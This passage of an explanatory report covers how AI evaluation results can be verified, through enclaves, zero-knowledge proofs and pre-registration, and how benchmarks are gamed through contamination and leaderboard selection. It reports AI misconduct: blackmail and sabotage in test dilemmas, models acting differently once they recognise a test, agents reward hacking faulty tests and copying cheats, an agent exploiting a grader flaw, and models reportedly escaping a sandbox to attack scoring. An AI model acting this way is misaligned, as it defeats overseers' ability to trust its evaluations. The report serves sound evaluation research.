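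An outside evaluator can run the evaluation again. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists confirming a developer's evaluations as one use of outside assessment in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). The two scores will rarely match exactly. If the evaluator draws 200 new requests of the same kind, chance can easily move the count by 11 in either direction. A count of 25 would therefore not show that the developer lied about the 18, though 40 would be hard to explain by chance.

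Access is a bigger problem. An evaluator who uses the developer's ordinary service has to trust the developer to connect it to the right model. The developer also receives the test questions in plain text, and they may end up in training data even if a contract forbids it. An evaluator with a copy of the weights would avoid both problems. But Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights to protect a test.

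An outsider who has the model's weights may not need to rerun the full evaluation. *TOPLOC* describes a program that records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations while the model writes an answer. The outsider can then check these fingerprints using a fraction of the computation needed to produce the answer.

Developers have begun to give evaluators internal access instead. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Such a team may be able to see how the company ran a test as well as the score. Readers still have to trust the team, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many open questions about the science and independence of AI evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing*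 (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to withstand deception, so that readers could tell how thorough an audit was.

An evaluator can also sign its record, which is the simplest kind of attestation. The signer combines a hash of the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since. The signature stops the signer from denying the record later, but the signer may have been wrong or lying. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a provider's own signature is only a statement by the party being checked for cheating.

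### A computer that its owner can't look into

With trusted hardware, a chip provides the signature instead of a person. An *enclave* is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter what runs there. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign hashes of the software it has loaded.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system on this basis at the University of Cambridge. An audit has four steps:

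1. The enclave starts from published software. It creates a new pair of keys and publishes the public one with the signed hashes.
2. The developer and the auditor each check that the hashes match the published software. The developer then encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them, and the auditor does the same with the test.
3. The enclave runs the test and computes the overall score.
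4. It publishes, in a public log, a signed statement with the score and the hashes of the model, the test program and the test data.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's servers, with 500 prompts from each of three tests. It had no graphics processor (GPU), so it produced fewer than two tokens a second, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same number of tokens cost $2.61 on an ordinary processor with as many cores, and 12 cents on a GPU. The audit cost about 48 times as much as ordinary GPU use, but the enclave accounted for a factor of only 2.2. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 excludes the enclave, because it compares the GPU with the ordinary processor. Compression also affected the result. The model scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU in the enclave, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9 per cent on the GPU.

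Newer GPUs have their own enclaves. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google had tested a commercial model this way. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with MLCommons prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content. The evaluators could not see the weights, and the design was meant to keep Google from seeing the prompts. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK institute, in 2024, used only the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

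Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5 per cent, but this figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, and they did not measure it in the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were now the main bottleneck. They do not report the model's scores.

The pilot also required more trust than the design calls for. An enclave normally protects its users unless the chip maker and the cloud provider work together against them. Here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that verified the chip's signature. Under the plan, each side could also hide parts of its code if those parts used only approved functions that can't send data out. Gemini depended on too much proprietary code for this, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not confirm that every hidden part was harmless.

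Enclaves can have flaws too, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks. The signed hashes cover the chip's firmware partly so that an auditor can refuse a chip with a known weakness.

### Proving the answers without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. If matrices A and B each have 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, computing their product takes 125 billion multiplications by the ordinary method. To test a claim that the product is C, a checker picks a random list of numbers, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes 75 million multiplications. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results almost certainly differ.

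Zero-knowledge proofs of AI models use more elaborate random checks. The developer commits to the weights by publishing a fingerprint of them, then answers random challenges about the calculation without revealing the weights. The challenges come from a hash of everything the developer has already committed to, so the developer can't choose easy ones. The answers go into a file that anyone can check later.

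South and colleagues applied this to evaluations, using a toolkit called ezkl. Their program turns a model stored in ONNX, the format that neural network verifiers also read, into a large set of equations. The developer runs the test as usual, then produces a proof for each answer and bundles the proofs with the score. The bundle establishes that weights with the published hash give those answers. A language model needs a separate proof for each token, and a single proof took 2,781 seconds for a tiny model with 250,000 parameters.

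Cryptographic proofs of inference have since become much faster to generate. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, at 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described a competing system and compared the two.

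| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl, 2024 | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token | 0.7 MB | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds per run | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion | About 1 second per 111 tokens | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |

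The times are not strictly comparable, because the systems prove different things on different hardware. A FlashProve proof by default covers a 1,024-token text but confirms only the next token, while a Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random choices made in writing it.

Proving still takes far more computation than running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve, and Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable. But proving may be quite affordable. Sable's proofs cost 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, so proving 200 exchanges of that length would cost about $13 and take five hours on one GPU. These proofs don't hide the weights, though, so they suit only models whose weights are already public.

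Both new systems also prove results about a slightly different model. The proofs need arithmetic without rounding, so each system replaces the model with a version that uses only integers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Test scores may change less. For two other Qwen models, they stayed within 1.7 points of the originals on a test of general knowledge and one of school mathematics. A proof of the integer version's score is therefore good evidence about the original, but it proves the score of the model that users get only if the developer serves the integer version.

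Song, an independent researcher, is trying to avoid this substitution by checking random samples of the ordinary calculation, allowing for rounding differences. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass.

Frontier developers have tried both technologies, Google in a pilot and Anthropic in a prototype. Anthropic presents FlashProve mainly as a way to prove which model produced a reply, though the same kind of proof could also help certify test scores.

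### A correct run of a bad test

An attestation proves that a certain program ran on certain inputs and gave a certain output, but unlike a SAT certificate, it doesn't prove that the output is correct. If HELM had been running in an enclave when it deleted Pythia's answers before scoring them, the chip would still have signed an accurate statement that Pythia scored zero.

A zero-knowledge proof is closer to a SAT certificate, because its validity doesn't depend on who produced it or on what machine. But it proves only that a particular model gave particular answers, and doesn't settle any of the judgements in the safety argument. South and colleagues accept this, writing that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

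### Is it the model that people use?

A developer could test a cautious model and sell a different one. Hashes make this easier to detect. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, a second enclave serves the model to users only if the weights match the hash in the audit record. FlashProve could instead prove that a reply came from a model to which the developer had committed. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report, proving which version is running appears feasible with current methods and would also help developers detect tampering by insiders.

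Proving that every reply came from the evaluated model would take a lot of computation, so South and colleagues suggest letting users challenge a few replies after receiving them. If a provider secretly used another model for 5 per cent of replies, 60 random challenges would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of exposing it. A provider that knew in advance which replies would be challenged could use the right model for only those.

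The developer's claim about harmful requests covers "Model A, version 3, with its standard filters", so matching weights are not enough to check it. The filters and any hidden instructions also affect the answers, so the developer would have to commit to them too.

### The runs that nobody sees

A developer can also run an honest test many times and publish the best result. As calculated earlier, a model that complies with 12 per cent of harmful requests has about a one-in-six chance of scoring under the 10 per cent limit on a sample of 200. With ten separate samples, the chance that at least one falls below it is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84 per cent. The developer could attach a valid proof to that result and not mention the others. Trask and colleagues cite the case of a frontier laboratory that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the one with the highest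 score.

The usual remedy is *pre-registration*. Before testing, the developer files a dated plan listing the tests it will run, how many times it will run them, and which results would lead to which decision. Afterwards it reports every planned run and explains any departures from the plan. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that this lets reviewers distinguish predictions from explanations researchers thought of after seeing the data, but notes that AI research venues do not require it.

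*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that plans for safety tests also state the smallest failure rate the test should be able to detect. Even if a model refuses all 200 requests in a test, its true rate of compliance could still be about 1.5 per cent.

Some researchers already register their plans in advance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers describe AI abilities, had a time-stamped plan on a public register and lists where it departed from that plan. For developers' reports on chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues give full credit only if the developer states whether it pre-registered its interpretation of the results, either publicly or with a credible third party. Using a third party suits plans that contain dangerous details. A developer could also publish a hash of a confidential plan and reveal the plan later, but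 it would have to register all its hashes in one place. Otherwise it could publish hashes of several plans and reveal only the plan that fits the results.

Pre-registration can't stop a developer from running the test privately first and then filing a plan it knows will succeed. An outside evaluator can prevent that by keeping the questions secret, as MLCommons did with the prompts for the Google pilot. The pilot's enclave was designed to run code only after both sides approved it, so under that rule Google could not have made extra runs on those prompts without AVERI's consent.

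## Do AI safety benchmarks suffer the same overfitting as solver benchmarks?

Secret questions, like those in the Google pilot, stop a developer from storing the answers in advance, but the developer can still train a model on similar questions, or test many versions and publish the best score. Solver competitions have had similar problems for decades, but these problems are harder to detect in AI testing because a high score rarely comes with proof that the answers are right. AI models can also recognise that they are being tested, which solvers don't do unless someone programs them to.

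### Questions the model has already seen

The counterpart of Weber's lookup solver is contamination, which can happen by accident when developers collect training text from websites that include the test.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment with deliberate contamination. One copy of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5 per cent on six benchmarks. Another trained on slightly fewer examples, including three copies of all six benchmarks, and averaged 53.3 per cent. That score would look less suspicious than the perfect score of Weber's program, because the model still got nearly half the answers wrong and a copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2 per cent. Contamination raised the score on one mathematics contest from 21.7 to 40 per cent but left the score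 on another at 77.5, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for it.

One major benchmark is no longer useful because of contamination. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming tasks, and developers routinely reported scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a different benchmark because this one is increasingly contaminated. OpenAI also found faulty scoring when it reviewed the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6 per cent of the benchmark. At least 59.4 per cent of those, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Scores had already reached 80.9 per cent, so models had little room left to improve without the help of contamination.

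Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways that information about the answers can reach a model:

| Route | Example | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test questions are in the training data | Keeping the questions secret |
| Derivative | A medical test is based on published case reports that are in the training data | Checking the sources, or asking questions that combine several |
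| Temporal | The model has to predict an event that the training data already report | Asking about events that are still unresolved |
| Distributional | A new word problem follows a familiar template | Changing the names, numbers and irrelevant details |
| Acquired | An agent finds the answer online or in the test files during the test | Isolating the agent and reading its logs |

A secret test set blocks only the direct route. Angulo and colleagues also had two people check 41 documents about AI models and evaluations, and none addressed all five routes.

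### Training on cases that resemble the test

Tuning a solver on known problems is legitimate, and so is training a model to behave well in situations like those in a safety test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how far such training carries over. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 per cent of the time.

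| Extra training data | Size, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and better explanations of the reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising *users* about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

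Training on similar dilemmas almost eliminated the misbehaviour on this test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Anyone who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Training on the advice conversations, which looked quite different from the test, matched the best result with far less data and did better in the audits.

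Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had some training on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

In both fields, improvements carried over to new cases of the same kind but not reliably to a different use. The AI agents that Yu and colleagues used to tune solvers on the 2024 competition did well on the 2025 problems, which came from the same competition. A closer parallel to the safety results is Kochemazov's finding that a solver built for single questions had almost no advantage when other programs called it repeatedly. A company can check a solver on its own problems before relying on it, but with a safety test, the different use may be a rare situation that nobody has thought to test.

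### When the best models all score the same

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if the best models are close to the highest score anyone has achieved and the differences between them could be due to chance. To measure this, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get *R*, then calculate *e* to the power of −*R*². The result is 1 if there is no gap and approaches 0 as *R* grows. They class a result of at least 0.7 as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met that threshold, and 14 of those had a result of at least 0.9.

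The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To keep very large tests from dominating, they treat a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. Suppose the best model scores 90 per cent on a test with 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88. If the test is treated as having 100 questions, the standard error of the gap is 4.4 points and the index is 0.82, so the test counts as highly saturated. If all 10,000 questions count, the standard error is 0.44 points and the index is practically zero. When they tried counting every question, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same category. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

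Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how saturation was calculated. Of the tests over five years old, 55 per cent were highly saturated, compared with 43 per cent of those under two years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

Some solver benchmarks are saturated too. The best solver answered 98 per cent of the bit-vector problems, for example, and it really did solve them. A language model's high score might also reflect real ability, but it might instead come from contamination, meaning that test questions appeared in the model's training data.

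### Publishing the best of many tries

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many private versions there and made only one public. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on the site.

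How much this inflates a rating is disputed. One part of the study gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, while its summary of findings gives about 100 points for ten. Arena replied that these figures come from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes come in.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues gives a rough check. They secretly entered two identical copies of a model in Arena, and the copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Arena correctly objected that the margins overlap, so the ratings don't really differ. But four other models ranked between the two copies, and a developer could have published the higher rating. With margins of that size, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would on average be rated about 20 points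 too high.

New votes remove this kind of luck, but developers still gain an advantage by picking the version that best suits Arena's voters. Arena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That depends on whether the votes reflect what matters elsewhere. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different shares of Arena data and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The small model won 23.5 per cent of comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9 per cent when trained with 70 per cent Arena data. Its score on the general knowledge test MMLU went from 66.5 to 65.9. Arena points out that an AI model judged these comparisons, so they don't show how people would have voted.

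Particle News reports that Google DeepMind disputed some of the study's numbers. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters. Willison also complained that Arena's first reply to the study skipped the main issue, that developers could hide their lower scores.

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions before release, with no fixed limit, and get the results privately. Arena now labels a rating from such tests as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release.

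### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score may be accurate for the test but wrong for ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

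These figures measure how well models recognize a test when asked, so they are closer to an upper limit on how often models notice one unprompted. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from what a company's own users write. The style of the model that wrote a transcript also affected the ratings.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, so such a change is at least possible. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model had remarked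 so often that it was being tested.

The effect on a score could be large. Suppose the model that complied with 18 of 200 harmful requests had recognised 150 of them as tests and refused those for that reason. All 18 failures would come from the other 50 requests, a rate of 36 per cent. The published figure would still be 9 per cent, with the same confidence interval, because the interval accounts for chance but not for a model behaving differently when it recognises a test. A score can also overstate the failure rate, if a model behaves badly because it believes nothing in the test is real.

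### Agents that learn how they are scored

Angulo and colleagues recount that AI models OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment in July 2026, and that an independent investigation by METR found the attack targeted the scoring system.

Agents can also pick up ways of cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified and forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code.

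| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with an empty record, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Even agents working alone cheated more when they read the sentence about which code would be accepted. Of the 68 who read it, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and didn't read it. In networks of 256 agents where no work was labelled as accepted, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A warning from an honest agent reduced cheating a lot if it came before the system had accepted a cheat. When it came later, 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

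Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. In the large networks, however, no agent cheated on the second problem.

About 80 per cent of the agents used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But for the OpenAI model, an agent's score when working alone would be a poor guide to its behaviour in a team, so an agent's evaluation record should state what other agents' work it could see.

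### Which of the solvers' defences still work?

New problems, the solver field's best defence, also protect AI tests against memorised answers. But new questions can closely resemble old ones. Of the December 2024 Arena prompts that Singh and colleagues received, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January 2025. A model can also do well on new questions because it has learned the template. Kutasov's audits revealed the remaining misbehaviour because they used situations of a different kind from the training cases, and that difference matters more than when the situations were written.

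*Hidden test sets* help less than one might expect. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so they could have missed a sizeable benefit. Secrecy makes direct contamination much less likely, but a model may still recognise the style of a test. Hidden tests can also check agents' work. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes tests the agents can't see.

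*Scrambling* a problem written in English means rewording it. SMT-COMP's scrambler can't change the answer to a problem, but rewording can, so someone has to judge whether each reworded question still means the same thing. Rewording is also weak protection against contamination. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test questions brought a 13-billion-parameter model up to GPT-4's level. Filters that look for matching text didn't catch the rephrased questions.

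Rewording is more useful as a diagnostic, much as shuffling was for Biere and Heule. Some models that do well on newly written word problems fail when the names change or an irrelevant clause is added. Angulo and colleagues therefore suggest that evaluators choose the changes before scoring and report results for both the original and changed versions. A clear drop on the changed version would suggest that the model relied on familiar patterns.

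*Caps on contributors* are more useful for limiting how many versions a developer tests than how many questions one person writes, since many AI tests have a single group of authors. Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena limit each developer to three private versions at a time, similar to the SAT competition's cap on entries, and publish every score. A cap would reduce the benefit of luck and limit how much data a developer collects. When Singh and colleagues entered three versions instead of one, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. Arena has not adopted the cap, so its effect on the ratings is unknown.

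*Mandatory certificates* work for AI only where someone can define a correct answer exactly. A model can supply a Lean proof with a mathematical result, but the checker has to be sound. The technology site tbreak describes an experiment in which 100 agents worked on formal proofs and one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The group had solved 37 problems honestly, then used the flaw to clear the other 34 in 27 minutes. Software tests are weaker evidence than formal proofs, as SWE-bench Verified and Vaid's faulty tests show. No certificate exists for a claim that a model won't help people do harm, so the defence that did most to make SAT results trustworthy is unavailable for the safety claims that most need it.

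### Does a shared format make overfitting worse?

A shared format makes a test easier to run and therefore easier to optimise for, as probably happened with DIMACS and one-shot solving. If regulators asked every AI developer for the same score in the same format, developers would have a strong reason to train for that test. Publishing each question and answer would make this easier, because they could end up in the next model's training data.

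On the other hand, many kinds of overfitting show up only in data on individual questions. Such data exposed the duplicates in the SMT library and the two runs of Entity-Matching that shared no questions. Using the same software also helps. Li and colleagues' tool works with any test that runs in Inspect, so evaluators can measure how recognisable a test is without building new software for each one.

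The risk of overfitting comes mainly from reusing questions, and a standard format for recording results doesn't require reusing them. Evaluators could keep the format fixed, change the questions regularly, and give auditors the individual answers in confidence until they retire a set of questions.

A format can also include questions about overfitting. Angulo and colleagues offer a short machine-readable form that covers contamination and accepts "unknown" as an answer. But when two people used the same categories to assess published documents, their agreement was poor, with a median of 0.21 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about whether a category applied, not about what the documents stated. One person who repeated the work reached 0.84 agreement with their own first assessments, so individuals read the categories fairly consistently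 but differently from each other.

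## What do AI laws and official bodies ask developers to report, and in what form?

The European Union and California both require developers of the most advanced AI models to document their safety tests. Neither requires a particular file format for the results, so regulators will mostly receive prose. European lawmakers have postponed the documentation duties for other AI systems, partly because technical standards were late. They have also dropped one plan for a compulsory template.

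### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats AI systems and AI models separately. A system counts as high-risk if it is used for certain sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Its provider, usually the company that sells it, must write technical documentation showing that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act lists the minimum contents, including the testing procedures, the metrics, and test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It doesn't specify fields or a file type.

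Nobody has to produce this documentation yet. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, moved them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Lawmakers blamed the delay on late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into technical steps, and authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the requirement. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard could set out how to measure it. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, a notice from Denmark's standards body, Danish Standards, says the postponement should give companies access to the standards before the requirements apply.

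Under the amending regulation, the European Commission must also create a simplified documentation form for smaller companies, and the bodies that certify high-risk systems must accept it. The Commission can no longer impose a template for providers' plans to monitor systems after release. Instead, it will publish a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, because lawmakers wanted providers to be able to fit the plan to their own organisation.

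One new provision lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights request documentation in a "machine-readable format" from the authorities that supervise the market. The regulation doesn't specify which fields the files should have, so files from two authorities could both comply even if no single program could compare them.

### A form and a report for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, from a website about the Act. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

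Developers can more easily show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The 2026 regulation states that the code does not give signatories a presumption of conformity, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it does.

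Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the code's transparency chapter, offer developers a form for the basic facts about a model. The *Model Documentation Form* is a Word file with tick boxes, numbers and free text. It gives different readers different amounts of detail:

| Item | AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
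|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range, such as 50–100 billion | A range |
| Computation used in training | At least two significant figures | The order of magnitude | Nothing |
| How the developer trained the model | About 400 words | About 400 words | Nothing |
| Proof of which model it is, such as a hash | Yes, if available | Yes, if available | Nothing |

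Companies building on the model receive their part of the form without asking, but the authorities have to request theirs. A program could extract the numbers and ticked boxes, but little from the written descriptions. The form has no field for evaluation results. The closest items are the size and character of the test data and whether the evaluation code is available.

Evaluation results go in a separate Model Report, which the code's safety chapter requires only for the most advanced models. Signatories must normally give it to the AI Office by the time they release the model in Europe, unredacted except where national security laws require redactions. Like a safety case, the report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also contain all evaluation results relevant to those risks, and explain the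 tasks, the scoring and how testers tried to get the best performance from the model. For their most capable models, signatories generally have to update the report every six months, with a version number and a list of changes.

For each relevant evaluation, the developer adds at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five examples can show what a test was like, but they are too few to check its score. If a model complied with 18 of 200 harmful requests, five randomly chosen answers would include no harmful ones 62 per cent of the time.

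The code also lets developers choose how to express risk. If one developer rates a risk "moderate" and another estimates a 1 to 2 per cent chance of €10–20 billion in damage, neither a program nor a careful reader could tell which risk is greater.

Reports of serious incidents have more structure. Developers must include the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model involved. The first report is due within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within ten days if it has led to a death. A program could check that a report arrived on time and had something under each heading, but people would have to judge whether it explained the cause correctly.

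### California's public reports

California enacted its law on advanced AI models, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Developers must publish a report covering the model's abilities, the results of risk assessments and any third-party evaluations, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* by the law firm Latham & Watkins. They must also send summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has to set up a confidential way to receive them. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

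SB 53 lists the topics developers must report on but does not specify data fields. According to CalMatters, large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice. If a standards body adopted a format for evaluation results, developers would have to explain their approach to such standards without any change in the law, though they could still decide not to use the format.

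Developers may be able to use one document for both California and the EU. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer's framework might look like. It draws mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53, and it is a model for a written document rather than a data file.

| Rules | What developers report about evaluations | Who receives it | Prescribed form | Could a program process it? |
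|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Test procedures, metrics, logs and signed reports | National authorities and certifying bodies | List of contents; simplified form planned for smaller companies | Not reliably |
| EU code, documentation form | No results | AI Office and national authorities on request; companies building on the model | Word form | The numbers and tick boxes |
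| EU code, Model Report | All relevant results, methods and at least five samples per evaluation | AI Office | List of contents | Not reliably |
| California, SB 53 | Results of risk assessments and third-party evaluations | The public; summaries of internal assessments to the state | List of topics | Not reliably |

Regulators could now use a language model to read these documents and put the scores in a table despite differences in layout, although someone would have to check the table for errors. The model could not recover a temperature setting that the developer never wrote down. The scores would also lack the agreed meanings that companies attach to each figure in their accounts using XBRL, a tagging format.

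Regulators can punish false statements, unlike EvalEval, the coalition behind Every Eval Ever. For most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the amended AI Act lets the AI Office inspect premises, demand access to the system and fine the company for incorrect or misleading information.

### What the official institutes recommend

Government AI institutes have begun to agree on what a good evaluation report contains. Their international network, founded in 2024, has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep logs. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, from the US standards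 institute.

The Canadian institute deals with reporting in more detail in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government website. It asks evaluators to disclose, at a minimum:

- the purpose of the evaluation and the kind of use it is meant to represent;
- what they measured and how, including the prompt and version of any AI model that scored the answers;
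- the version and settings of the model they tested;
- the uncertainty and limits of the result;
- any conflict of interest.

A program could check part of this list. For instance, the post gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 for a score of 83 out of 100, and a program can recompute that interval from the score. It can also confirm that each setting has a value. But only a reader can tell whether the questions suit the stated purpose.

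The Canadian institute favours openness by default, but it says evaluators should not publish questions about building weapons or methods for defeating a model's safeguards. It also says they should withhold a large share of their test questions so that developers can't train on them. It recommends that evaluators give different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the model's developer. Under the European code, developers also agree not to train on the inputs or outputs of certain outside tests without the evaluators' permission.

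These bodies recommend what to report but don't require a file format. The Canadian post says templates will likely become more common but must stay flexible, and it links to one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### How would anyone know whether a format helped?

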